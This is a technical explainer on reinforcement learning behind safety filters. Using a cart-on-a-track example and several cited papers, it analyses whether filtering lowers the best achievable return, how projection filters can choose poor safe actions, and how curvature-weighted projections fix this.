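# When reinforcement learning behind a safety filter finds the best safe policy

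## Safety filters and the decision process they create

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Errors are harmless in a simulator, but some can do serious damage on a drone, a car or a power grid, so engineers often place a second program between the agent and the machine. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes this program, a safety filter, as an automatic process that monitors a running system and changes its next action if that action could lead to catastrophe. The agent proposes an action, and the filter either lets it through or executes a different one.

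When the agent proposes a dangerous action, it sees the result of the filter's substitute and collects the substitute's reward, so it never finds out what the dangerous action would have done. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that the learning algorithm then in effect works in a protected environment instead of the true one. The engineers want the agent to earn as much reward as possible without ever failing. The agent solves the slightly different problem of earning as much as possible in an environment where the filter can replace its actions. It isn't obvious that the two problems have the same answer.

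If a safety filter lowers the best performance an AI system can reach, its developers have a standing reason to loosen the filter. This matters for any system whose safety case relies on a verified filter around an unverified learner. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes such filters for generative AI. In its example, an assistant changes its advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user is harmed.

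### Markov decision processes

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts: a set S of states, a set A of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes a reward worth less the later it comes. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action.

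A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly at random. Running it produces a stream of rewards, and their discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, is the return. The value function V^π(s) is the return to expect when the agent starts in s and follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the return to expect when the agent first takes action a, whatever π would have picked, and follows π from then on:

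Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V^π(s′)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states. In each state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value. Many learning algorithms estimate Q from experience, and a filter alters that experience.

### Failure, safety and a cart on a track

The model defines a failure set F, the states that the system must never enter. A state outside F can still be unsafe if failure has become unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Safety therefore depends on the maximal safe set, written Ω below, which is the largest set of non-failure states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever.

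A safe action is then one that is certain to keep the next state inside Ω. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues require every possible outcome to lie in Ω when the outcome is partly random. They prove that, among policies that use the same rule at every time step, those that take only safe actions are exactly those that avoid failure with probability 1 from every starting state in Ω.

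For example, suppose a cart moves along a straight track, and its position x and speed v are whole numbers. In each step the cart first moves by its current speed, so x becomes x + v. The agent then changes v by −1, 0 or +1 (brake, hold or accelerate), though v never drops below 0. The track ends at 10, and any state with x > 10 is a failure.

Suppose the cart brakes as hard as it can. It moves v, then v − 1, and so on down to 1, which adds up to v(v+1)/2. So it comes to rest at

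D(x, v) = x + v(v+1)/2

If D is at most 10, constant braking keeps the cart on the track for ever, and the state belongs to Ω. The converse takes a little more work, because some cleverer policy might rescue a cart whose D is above 10. None can. Braking leaves D where it was, holding raises it by v, and accelerating raises it by 2v + 1. No action ever lowers it. A cart with D above 10 therefore either stops at some point, in which case its position equals D and lies past the end, or never stops, in which case it advances by at least 1 in every step and runs off the end anyway. The maximal safe set is exactly the set of states with

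x + v(v+1)/2 ≤ 10

When the cart is at x = 4 with v = 3, D = 4 + 6 = 10, so the state is only just safe. Braking leads to x = 7, v = 2, where D is still 10. Holding leads to x = 7, v = 3, where D is 13, and accelerating leads to x = 7, v = 4, where D is 17. Braking is therefore the only safe action. A check on the next position alone would allow all three actions, because each takes the cart to 7, well short of the end. But after holding, even the hardest braking takes the cart from 7 to 10 and then to 12.

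For systems less obliging than the cart, Hsu and colleagues describe a general recipe. Take a margin g(s) that is negative exactly in the failure states (for the cart, 10 − x) and solve

W(s) = min{ g(s), max over actions of W(s′) }

with W(s′) evaluated under the worst disturbance that could strike. The states where W is zero or more make up Ω. For the cart the solution is W = 10 − D, which is the formula above in another dress. The trouble is the cost: solving the equation on a grid takes time and memory that grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous ones. Most robots have far more, so engineers usually settle for an approximation of Ω or for a smaller safe set inside it.

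### What the filter does with an action

A safety filter is a function φ that maps the state s and the proposed action a to the executed action φ(s, a). Filters differ in what they do when they reject a proposed action.

A projection filter executes the closest allowed action, meaning the allowed a′ that makes the squared distance ‖a′ − a‖² smallest. A fallback filter doesn't search. It executes a action fixed in advance for that state, such as an emergency stop:

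φ(s, a) = a if a is allowed in s, and ψ(s) otherwise

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this action replacement, a term they also use for filters that draw the substitute ψ(s) at random from the allowed actions. At x = 4, v = 3 the cart's two filters agree because braking is the only allowed action. At x = 4, v = 2 they differ. D is 7, so holding the speed is safe (D becomes 9) and accelerating is not (D becomes 12). If the agent proposes to accelerate, projection holds the speed at 2, while a braking fallback cuts it to 1.

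A safety filter can also keep the agent from choosing a forbidden action in the first place, as shields often do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) uses a finite model to compute how likely each action is to end in an unsafe state, then deletes the riskier actions from the MDP that the agent learns in.

Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect if, in every state of Ω, it always returns a safe action and leaves every safe action unchanged. The definition doesn't specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so both of the cart's filters are perfect. A conservative filter also blocks some safe actions. For example, an engineer who wants two units of track in reserve might require D ≤ 8. A cart at x = 1, v = 2 could safely accelerate, but this filter blocks the action because D would be 9.

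Real filters are normally conservative in this way. As Krasowski and colleagues point out, a verification routine must never pass an unsafe action, but it may well reject a safe action it cannot prove safe. The actions it passes are generally only a subset of the safe ones.

### The filtered MDP

From the agent's side, the filter is just part of how the world responds. Oh and colleagues write the resulting process, the filtered MDP, with two substitutions:

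P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

Each proposed action has the transition probabilities and reward of the executed action. The agent may still propose any action in A, but the state space shrinks to Ω, because a system that starts in Ω behind a perfect filter never leaves it. If the fallback is random, the transition probabilities and reward are averages over the possible substitute actions. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use the same construction to train a humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom to keep clear of people.

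In the filtered MDP of the cart, all three proposals at x = 4, v = 3 make the cart brake and arrive at x = 7, v = 2. Proposing to accelerate is therefore no worse than proposing to brake, and the agent cannot learn to prefer braking from experience in that state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing, where several proposed actions lead to the same executed action and the learner cannot tell them apart by their results.

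One can also treat the filter as the last stage of the policy and leave the environment unchanged. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the optimal value function is the same in both formulations, although the learning algorithms can still behave differently.

### Four returns

The cart's reward in each step is the distance it covers, with discount factor γ = 0.9, and the cart starts at rest at x = 0. Four numbers could measure how well the agent does.

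The unconstrained optimum is the highest return that any policy can reach when safety is ignored. The cart accelerates in every step, reaching speeds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and runs off the end of the track. Its return is γ/(1 − γ)² = 90.

The constrained optimum is the highest return that any policy obeying the safety constraint can reach in the original MDP. The best safe run has speeds 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0. It covers all ten units of track as early as the constraint permits and earns 7.14. The constraint itself, rather than the filter, accounts for the gap between 90 and 7.14.

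The filtered optimum is the highest return that any policy can reach in the filtered MDP. It is again 7.14 behind either of the cart's perfect filters, an instance of the general equality that Oh and colleagues prove. The best run behind the conservative filter with D ≤ 8 is 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, which earns 5.88. The constrained and filtered optima might differ mainly because, as here, the best safe policy may need an action that the filter blocks. They can also differ because the filter enforces a different notion of safety from the constraint, such as an absolute ban where the constraint tolerates a small risk, or because the filter lets unsafe actions through.

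Zhang and colleagues show departures in both directions on a continuous problem similar to the cart, where the position limit is 1 either side of the centre and the reward is highest at 2. The analytical optimal controller earned −219.37, and an agent that learned behind an exact filter came within 0.03 of that. Behind a filter built on a simplified model that ignores the acceleration limit, the return was −241.39 at a strict setting and −187.46 at a lax one, but no run at the lax setting stayed within bounds.

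The last of the four numbers is the return of a policy that is learned without a filter and then run behind one. It can't exceed the filtered optimum, because that policy is also available in the filtered MDP, but it can be lower. For example, the cart's unconstrained policy is "always accelerate". Behind a projection filter, it happens to achieve the full 7.14. With the braking fallback, its return drops to 7.09. At x = 8, v = 1, holding would be safe, but the agent proposes to accelerate, so the filter brakes and the cart stops at 9 before covering the last unit, which takes one extra step. An agent trained behind the same filter could have learned that proposing to hold gives a higher return.

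The loss is trivial in this example but may not be in others. In a simulated task where a car earns reward by circling fast between walls, Zhang and colleagues compared their full method with a version whose policy did not learn through the filter. The average return was 19.20 for the full method and 8.96 for the other version. The gap is a rough estimate, since each version had only three training runs and the lower figure had a standard deviation of 5.21. The policy may also not account for the whole gap, because the second version learned its filter at the same time, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the stream of unsafe proposals made a good filter harder to learn. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, for the related reason that the policy can then learn to avoid needless overrides.

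Researchers disagree about how filtering affects performance. Oh and colleagues argue that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce performance in the long run. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) that projection can disrupt learning and leave the learned policy suboptimal, and Jansen and colleagues warn that a shield may restrict exploration and lead to suboptimal policies. The two sides disagree partly because they are comparing different returns out of the four.

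## The case that a filter costs nothing in the long run

Many engineers expect a filter to hurt performance, partly because adding one to a finished controller often does. According to Oh and colleagues, a policy that doesn't account for the filter typically keeps proposing unsafe actions and the filter keeps overriding them, so the system chatters back and forth instead of doing its task.

Their reply concerns agents that learn behind the filter from the start. They prove that, if the filter is perfect, the best policy behind it performs as well as the best policy that satisfies the safety constraint. If such an agent eventually finds the best policy behind the filter, its only loss comes from the safety constraint itself. In the cart example, that loss is the drop from 90 to 7.14.

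### What the theorem requires and what it delivers

Oh and colleagues require the agent to maximise expected return while keeping the probability of ever entering the failure set at zero. They assume that the filter is perfect, that every training episode starts inside the maximal safe set Ω, that rewards are bounded, and that the transition probabilities, the reward and the filter stay the same over time. Further technical conditions ensure that the averages exist when there are infinitely many states or actions.

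Under these assumptions the agent never fails, even at the start of training, when the actions it proposes are close to random. This is because the episode starts in Ω and the filter executes only safe actions, which keep the next state in Ω.

A learning algorithm that converges on every MDP with bounded rewards, discounting and fixed probabilities also converges on the filtered MDP, because the filtered MDP is itself an MDP of that kind. The algorithm receives only a stream of states, proposed actions, rewards and next states, and its convergence proof does not depend on whether a filter helped to produce them. Oh and colleagues give tabular Q-learning as one example, provided that the usual conditions on step sizes and exploration still hold behind the filter.

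The last part of the theorem concerns policies whose return in the filtered MDP is within some small ε of the filtered optimum from every state in Ω. When such a policy runs in the original MDP through the same filter, it never fails, and its return is within the same ε of the constrained optimum.

Oh and colleagues describe the policy as "agnostic" to the filter, meaning that the learning algorithm needs no model of the filter and no extra reward terms for overrides. The policy still has to train with the filter in place, and it has to keep the filter afterwards because it may have learned to propose unsafe actions that the filter turns into good ones. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, had already pointed out that the shield has to stay on after training if the agent credits the substitute action's reward to the action it proposed, since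 unsafe proposals can then easily be part of an optimal policy.

### Why the two optima are equal

The constraint applies to whole futures, but a filter acts on one action at a time, so Oh and colleagues first turn the constraint into a rule about single actions. No policy can avoid failure with certainty from a state outside Ω. If one could, it would never leave the set of states from which it succeeds, because if it could reach a state from which it might fail, it might already fail from where it started. Adding that set to Ω would then give a larger safe set, but Ω is already the largest.

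So no fixed policy is certain to avoid failure when it starts outside Ω, and a single unsafe action may lead there. A policy satisfies the constraint from every state in Ω exactly when it takes only safe actions.

Write A_safe(s) for the set of safe actions in state s. The proof compares two Bellman operators. A Bellman operator takes any guess V at the value of each state and returns a new guess by looking one step ahead and choosing the best action. For the original MDP with its constraint, the operator is

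(T_safe V)(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′) | s, a] }

For the filtered MDP, it is

(T_φ V)(s) = max over a in A of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′) | s, φ(s, a)] }

A perfect filter returns only safe actions and leaves every safe action unchanged, so the executed actions φ(s, a), taken over all a in A, are exactly the actions in A_safe(s). The two maxima therefore range over the same actions, with the same rewards and next states, so the two operators are identical.

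The cart at x = 4, v = 2 illustrates the equality. Braking and holding the speed are both safe, with best returns of 5.25 and 5.34, while accelerating is unsafe. The best value under the constraint is therefore 5.34. In the filtered MDP, the agent can propose any of the three actions. A projection filter replaces "accelerate" with "hold", so proposing to brake, hold or accelerate has a value of 5.25, 5.34 or 5.34, respectively. A braking fallback replaces "accelerate" with "brake", so the values are 5.25, 5.34 and 5.25. The maximum is 5.34 with either filter. A poor substitute lowers the value of the unsafe proposal, but the agent can always get the better action by proposing it directly.

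The remaining step is standard. If two guesses differ by at most d in any state, then after one application of the operator they differ by at most γd. With γ = 0.9 the gap shrinks by at least a tenth each time. Repeated application therefore drives every initial guess towards one and the same function, the operator's only fixed point, and that function gives the optimal value of each state. Since the operators are identical, so are their fixed points:

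V*_φ(s) = V*_safe(s) for every s in Ω

This settles the matter for optimal policies, but a learning algorithm usually delivers one that is only nearly optimal. Oh and colleagues handle this by defining the executed policy, which is what the learned policy and the filter do together. Say the learned policy at x = 4, v = 2 proposes braking with probability 0.1, holding with 0.2 and accelerating with 0.7. Behind the projection filter, the executed policy brakes with probability 0.1 and holds with 0.9. The rewards and transitions of the filtered MDP are by definition those of the executed action, so the learned policy earns in the filtered MDP exactly what the executed policy earns in the original one. Hence

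V_exec(s) = V_φ^π(s) ≥ V*_φ(s) − ε = V*_safe(s) − ε

and the filter adds nothing to the shortfall ε.

Oh and colleagues summarise their result as one about a "sufficiently permissive" filter, although the proof requires a perfect one. For a single task, the filter only needs to pass an optimal safe action in each state along the way. If the cart's task were to park at x = 5, even the conservative filter with D ≤ 8 would not reduce the best achievable performance, because D never falls and a cart that comes to rest at 5 has had D ≤ 5 throughout. With a perfect filter, the equality holds for every reward, so an engineer can compute the filter once and reuse it for any number of tasks, as long as the dynamics and the failure set don't change. Oh and colleagues advise training and deploying with the most permissive filter available.

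### Earlier proofs

The idea of counting the filter as part of the environment is older than Oh and colleagues' theorem, which they present as the first of its kind. Alshiekh and colleagues had already used the idea to show that learning algorithms still converge behind a shield. Their shields enforce rules that can involve memory. In one example, a controller opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. Whether the controller may close the valve depends on when it last opened it, so the water level alone doesn't determine which actions the shield allows.

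Alshiekh and colleagues combine the states of the environment and the shield into one larger MDP. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one, under two conditions. The learner has to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's (unless the safety rule needs no memory), and the shield has to choose its substitute actions by a fixed rule.

They prove that the shield interferes as little as its information permits, but not that the resulting optimum is the constrained one. They compute the shield from a coarse model of the environment, and it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with that model, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. The shield for the tank blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because up to 2 litres a second might flow in for three seconds while nothing flows out. In a tank with a weaker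 inflow, the same block would be stricter than necessary, and the best safe policy might need the blocked action.

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, come much closer to the later theorem. Their agent learns from images. A separate object detector locates the hazards, a formally verified monitor checks each proposed action, and a random safe action replaces any unsafe one. They prove two lemmas about the environment with this filter added, which they treat as a wrapped environment. The first is that every safe policy has the same transition probabilities and expected rewards in the wrapped environment as in the original. The second is that every policy in the wrapped environment has a matching safe policy in the original. Together the lemmas imply that the best return in the wrapped environment equals the best return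 of any safe policy.

Oh and colleagues define a filter as a fixed map from proposals to executed actions, so the random substitute is a useful addition. In the cart example, a random choice between braking and holding makes the proposal to accelerate worth 5.29, the average of 5.25 and 5.34. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the optimum doesn't change. Hunt and colleagues prefer random substitutes because a fixed one causes action aliasing, which gives the agent no reason to avoid unsafe actions.

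Oh and colleagues acknowledge this work but argue that it does not prove optimality for the original problem, because it never identifies the maximal safe set. They describe the gap fairly, but it is narrower than their claim to a first proof suggests. Hunt and colleagues define a safe policy as one that takes only actions their checker accepts. If the checker accepts every safe action, their lemmas already give the equality, at least for finite action sets. Oh and colleagues add the link from taking only safe actions to never failing, extend the result to continuous states and actions, and explicitly treat nearly optimal policies.

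Their convergence claim is also more careful than that of Hunt and colleagues, who infer that an algorithm converges in the wrapped environment from its convergence in the original environment alone. Hunt and colleagues' lemmas don't support that step, since an algorithm might converge in one environment but not the other.

Hunt and colleagues compared the learning algorithm PPO with and without the wrapper on four simulated tasks. The wrapped agent took no unsafe actions in training, while the unwrapped one took between 3,733 and 13,983. Final reward was equal or higher with the wrapper on three tasks and slightly lower on the fourth, at 0.228 against 0.233. But both agents struggled to learn at all on two of the tasks, so those results can't show whether the wrapped agent came near the constrained optimum.

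### Filtering the environment or filtering the policy

The optimum is the same whether the filter counts as part of the environment or of the policy, as Markgraf and colleagues prove for projection filters. They reason that in both cases the policy proposes an action, the filter projects it, and the environment returns a reward and a next state. A given policy therefore produces the same states and rewards either way, and so has the same value.

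We still have to show that the best policy in one arrangement is also the best in the other. Suppose that some policy with a built-in filter earned a strictly higher return than the optimum of the filtered environment. It executes only allowed actions, which the filter leaves unchanged. An agent in the filtered environment could therefore propose the same actions and earn the same return, which contradicts the assumption that this return is higher than the optimum there.

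Like the proof by Oh and colleagues, this one depends at its core on the filter being able to output every allowed action, but it establishes less about the original problem. Markgraf and colleagues assume that the allowed actions form a convex set, so that the closest allowed action is unique. They note that engineers commonly obtain such a set by fitting a simple shape inside the true one. If the shape leaves out an action that the best safe policy needs, the two arrangements still share an optimum, but it performs worse than that policy. Markgraf and colleagues also concede that the result offers limited practical guidance for continuous problems, where algorithms rarely find an optimal policy.

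### Learned filters and opponents

Zhang and colleagues restate the equality for systems without randomness, and they state explicitly that the class of policies the agent searches must contain an optimal one. A neural network that is too small, or that receives too little information about the state, may be unable to represent the best policy, with or without a filter.

Zhang and colleagues also say that the result doesn't guarantee anything for their own robot, because their filter is a neural network that only approximates the perfect one. The filter also keeps learning during training. They hold it fixed within each policy update, but the filtered MDP changes between updates, whereas the theorem assumes that it stays the same. In simulation, their humanoid still kept 97% of its unfiltered return on a walking task, with a safety rate of 99.95%. The filter may not have caused the 3% loss,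 since any policy that avoids the protected region might lose that much.

*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the equality to zero-sum games between two robots. Each robot has its own perfect filter and its own safe set, the states from which it can avoid failure whatever its opponent does. In place of an optimal policy, the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither robot can do better by changing only its own. The paper proves that an equilibrium of the filtered game, executed through the same filters, is also an equilibrium of the original game when both robots are limited to safe policies. If a robot could gain by switching to another safe policy, it could have made the same gain in the filtered game, because its filter would have let that policy's actions through.

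This theorem covers only opponents that also commit to safe policies, and it comes without a matching convergence result. The paper reports tests of its method on four-legged robots that race to each other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Some of the opponents used in the evaluation had no filter. In the symmetric game, the strongest opponent's win rate against the policies trained behind a filter was 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate. The corresponding margins against the other methods were 54 to 75 points.

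The same tournament shows why the policy has to train behind the filter. Four kinds of policy learned without the filter, which was then added at deployment. In the asymmetric version of the game, one robot attacks a line and the other defends it.

| Training method | Win rate in the symmetric game, without and with the added filter | Win rate in the asymmetric game, without and with the added filter |
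|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0%, 51.3% | 68.1%, 46.0% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8%, 53.5% | 51.4%, 41.6% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 37.6%, 40.5% | 22.3%, 30.6% |
| PPO with an adaptive penalty | 37.2%, 44.6% | 63.0%, 49.5% |
| Filter in training and deployment | 76.5% | 77.5% |

In the symmetric game, the added filter made every method safer and changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. In the asymmetric game, it lowered win rates by 10 to 22 points for three of the four methods. Some of these averages vary a lot between training runs, but the pattern fits the complaint about chattering controllers. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only policies that are near-optimal in the filtered game. Even the policies trained behind the filter violated a safety rule in about one game in ten.

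### The Safety Gymnasium experiment

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. Both use a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed target without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward by driving fast along the edge of a circle without crossing a wall.

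The car's observations have 72 dimensions in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many to compute Ω exactly. Oh and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy, which tries to keep the car safe, and a safety value function, which estimates how well the policy will succeed. They built two filters from these.

The value-based filter switches to the fallback policy when the learned safety value is below a threshold. It has no formal guarantee. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car nearly stops without failing on the way. A stationary car is safe in these tasks, so after any accepted action the fallback policy can still bring the car to safety, much as constant braking does for the cart on the track.

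The agents behind each filter learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous actions. Oh and colleagues compared them with two agents that had no filter. One used SAC, with each episode ending at the first violation. The other used constrained policy optimization (CPO), which is designed to keep the expected cost of violations within a set limit. They ran each method five times, and the main comparison covers 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

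The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in any run. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. On Goal, the two filtered agents and plain SAC reached about the same return, and CPO caught up only when it trained for much longer. On Circle, the agent behind the rollout-based filter did clearly better than all the others and learned faster. The agent behind the value-based filter and plain SAC performed about equally well, and CPO roughly matched them after extra training.

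These results show that a filter can prevent failures without any visible loss of return, which is useful in practice. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, which doesn't strictly apply to either filter because neither was perfect. Oh and colleagues also chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying a range of values and keeping the one with the highest return and the fewest violations. That is sensible engineering, but it means the filter's good return is partly due to the selection.

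The comparison with the unfiltered methods favors the filters in some respects. Training the fallback policy took 2 million steps, 20 times the budget for Goal, and neither the step counts nor the violation counts include that training. Oh and colleagues say they kept network capacity identical across methods, but their appendix lists two layers of 64 units for CPO and two layers of 256 for the SAC agents.

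The Goal task is also an easy test. As Oh and colleagues observe, the shortest path to the target often avoids the pillars and the wall anyway, so a filter rarely needs to intervene.

In Circle, the agent behind the rollout-based filter did clearly better than plain SAC, so the result doesn't simply confirm that filtering leaves long-run return unharmed. Every safe policy was also available to plain SAC and would have earned it the same return. Its best possible return was therefore at least the constrained optimum, which no safely filtered agent can exceed. Plain SAC must have stopped short of its own optimum, even though its learning curve had flattened out. The agent behind the value-based filter may have stopped short too, or its filter may have blocked actions that a better policy needs. Since plain SAC's curve flattened before it found its best policy, a flat curve doesn't show that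 the filtered agents had found theirs.

An older result from Alshiekh and colleagues shows that a learner can fall short of an optimum that the filter allows. They computed the filter, or shield, from an exact model of a small grid world with a moving opponent. Only one of the agents they tried found the best path. At each step, that agent submitted a ranked list of three actions and the shield executed the first safe one, with no penalty for corrections. Shielded agents that proposed a single action, or that were penalized for corrections, settled on worse paths. The penalty can't lower the best achievable return here, because the best policy never needs to propose an unsafe action, so the difference must come from how the agents learned.

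### The points that divide the two views

The equality of the two optima is a mathematical result, and critics of filtering don't need to deny it. The disagreement is about its assumptions and about what happens before an agent reaches the optimum:

- A filter chooses its substitute for the present step, without regard to later reward. An agent that trains behind the filter can learn to avoid a costly substitute by proposing something better, but the theorem offers no such assurance for a policy that trained without the filter.
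- The proof requires a filter that passes every safe action, and it gives no bound on the loss when a filter blocks some of them. *Turning Safety into Competence* lists the corresponding question for games as open.
- The constraint is an absolute ban on failure. If the designers would accept a small risk, the best acceptable policy may use actions that the filter blocks.
- The theorem passes on whatever convergence guarantee an algorithm already has. Many practical algorithms adjust a neural network in small steps towards higher return, and they may settle on a policy that is far from optimal.
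- "In the long run" has no length. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning behind a filter to future work, so the theorem is compatible with a filter that speeds learning up, as on Circle, and with one that slows it down.

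## The case that filtering spoils what was learned

A learned Q-function gives a value for every action, but a projection filter uses only the position of the best one. The agent picks the action with the best Q-value, and if that action is unsafe, the filter executes the closest safe action instead. The filter ignores how quickly the value drops in each direction, so it may choose a poor safe action over a good one that is slightly farther away.

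Gros and colleagues raise this objection to Q-learning followed by projection. They observe that the agent's choice is optimal whenever the filter leaves it unchanged, but in general not when the filter changes it. Their case rests on a lemma and a drawn counterexample, because their only simulation tests a policy gradient method, a kind of algorithm for which they derive separate corrections. They don't estimate how much performance is lost, which they say depends on the problem.

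### Searching the safe actions directly

Gros and colleagues count costs instead of rewards, as control engineers usually do, so a lower Q-value is better. Let Q⋆(s, a) be the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as the safety constraint allows:

Q⋆(s, a) = cost(s, a) + γ · E[min over a′ in A_safe(s′) of Q⋆(s′, a′)]

Their lemma assumes that the learned Q equals Q⋆ for every safe action. The best safe policy then takes the safe action with the lowest Q-value in each state:

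π_safe(s) = argmin over a in A_safe(s) of Q(s, a)

The proof is by contradiction. If another safe policy had a lower cost, then in at least one state it would take an action with a lower Q⋆ than the one π_safe takes. But both policies choose from the same safe actions, and π_safe takes the one with the lowest Q⋆.

The remedy follows directly: drop the projection and minimise Q over the safe actions.

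The same restriction must apply during training. Q-learning updates its estimate for an action by assuming that the agent will take the best-looking action in the next state. If that action is unsafe, the filter will block it, and the estimate will be too optimistic. Gros and colleagues therefore take the minimum over only the safe actions in the update. SARSA, a related method, uses the next action the agent takes. It needs no such change because the agent now takes only safe actions.

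Gros and colleagues also point out that a learned Q-function may be wrong outside the safe actions, and that its minimum may lie there. An agent that has only executed safe actions has no data on the others, so their Q-values are extrapolations. Projection may then start from an action the agent has never tried.

### A two-dimensional example

With a single input, a bowl-shaped cost and an interval of safe actions, the closest safe action is also the best one. With two inputs, this can fail. Suppose a vehicle has two motors with thrusts u = (u₁, u₂), and in some state the cost is

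Q(u) = ½(u − c)ᵀH(u − c), with c = (2, 0) and H = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

Multiplied out, this is

Q(u) = ½(u₁ − 2)² + ½(u₁ + u₂ − 2)²

So the first motor should deliver a thrust of 2, and the combined thrust of the two motors should also be 2. The ideal action is (2, 0), which has zero cost. Now suppose safety requires u₁ ≤ 1.

Projection moves (2, 0) to (1, 0). The first motor and the total thrust are now each 1 short of their targets, so the cost is ½ + ½ = 1. The best safe action is (1, 1), where the second motor makes up the missing thrust and the cost is ½, half that of the projected action. No safe action can do better, because the first motor's term is at least ½ whenever u₁ ≤ 1.

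The projection misses the better action, (1, 1), because its squared distance from (2, 0) is 2, while that of (1, 0) is 1. The filter could instead use (u − c)ᵀH(u − c), the squared distance in the norm given by H. Then the squared distance is 2 for (1, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), so the projection picks (1, 1). This works because the new squared distance is twice the cost.

An engineer could get the same result with the ordinary distance by having the agent output the first thrust and the total thrust. In those coordinates the ideal is (2, 2) and the closest point with u₁ ≤ 1 is (1, 2), so the second thrust is again 1. So whether ordinary projection does well can depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

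For a quadratic cost like this one, the projected action's cost is at most the best safe cost multiplied by the ratio of H's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, that is, of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. This is because the projected action is at least as close to c, in Euclidean distance, as the best safe action is. Here the ratio is about 6.9, and the projected action's cost is twice the best safe cost. The loss can be much larger when the cost is very steep in one direction and almost flat in another.

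### A projection weighted by curvature

Minimising Q over the safe actions is easy for two motors and a quadratic cost. Lin and Xu (2026) point out in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* that with a general Q-function the search is usually nonconvex, so it can get stuck in a local optimum and may be too slow for real-time control. As a compromise, they propose a filter that still projects but measures distance by the curvature of Q at the agent's preferred action, u_ref.

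Lin and Xu work with returns, so Q has a peak at u_ref instead of a minimum. Their weight matrix is W = −∇²Q(s, u_ref), the negated matrix of Q's second derivatives with respect to the action. The filter executes the safe action u that minimizes (u − u_ref)ᵀW(u − u_ref).

At the peak the slope of Q is zero, so for small moves Q drops by about half of this weighted squared distance. If Q is exactly quadratic, the approximation is exact and the filter picks the safe action with the highest Q-value, as the H-norm did for the two motors. Otherwise Lin and Xu bound the shortfall by

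L₂D³/(3μ³)

where L₂ limits how fast the curvature changes from one action to another, μ² is the smallest curvature in any direction, and D is the largest weighted distance from u_ref to the actions under comparison.

They also work out when the weighted projection beats the ordinary one. Let δ be the weighted distance from u_ref to the weighted filter's action, and suppose the ordinary projection's action is β times as far away. The gain in Q-value is then at least

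½(β² − 1)δ² − L₂D³/(3μ³)

For the two motors, δ = 1, β² = 2 and L₂ = 0, so the formula gives 0.5, which is the whole difference between the two actions. If the curvature changes quickly, the bound can be negative, in which case it guarantees nothing. The filter chooses only from allowed actions whatever the weights are, so a badly estimated W lowers performance but doesn't affect safety.

In Lin and Xu's simulation, a quadrotor followed a path around obstacles. Both kinds of projection avoided the obstacles, but the weighted one stayed closer to the path and lost less value, and it took a similar time to compute. This is modest evidence, since Lin and Xu show one task and give no averages over repeated runs.

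The method also has a weakness that follows from Gros and colleagues' remark about extrapolation. The filter only matters when u_ref is unsafe, and it then needs the curvature of Q at that action, where an agent that has trained safely has no data. Lin and Xu acknowledge that their filter depends on an accurate Q-function around u_ref, and they estimate theirs from flights of the original controller. They also define Q as if the agent could take any action in later steps, safe or not, but the action they call long-term optimal is optimal only if Q takes the constraint into account in those steps.

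### Policies that meet the filter only at deployment

Often the filter has no access to a Q-function. A team trains a controller for the task and adds a filter afterwards. The controller still acts as it learned to without the filter, which can cause chattering near the edge of the safe set.

In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) add that the filter's safe input may push the system away from the limit, after which the filter accepts the controller's input again and the controller drives the system straight back. They measure chattering by summing how much the executed input changes from one time step to the next over the whole run.

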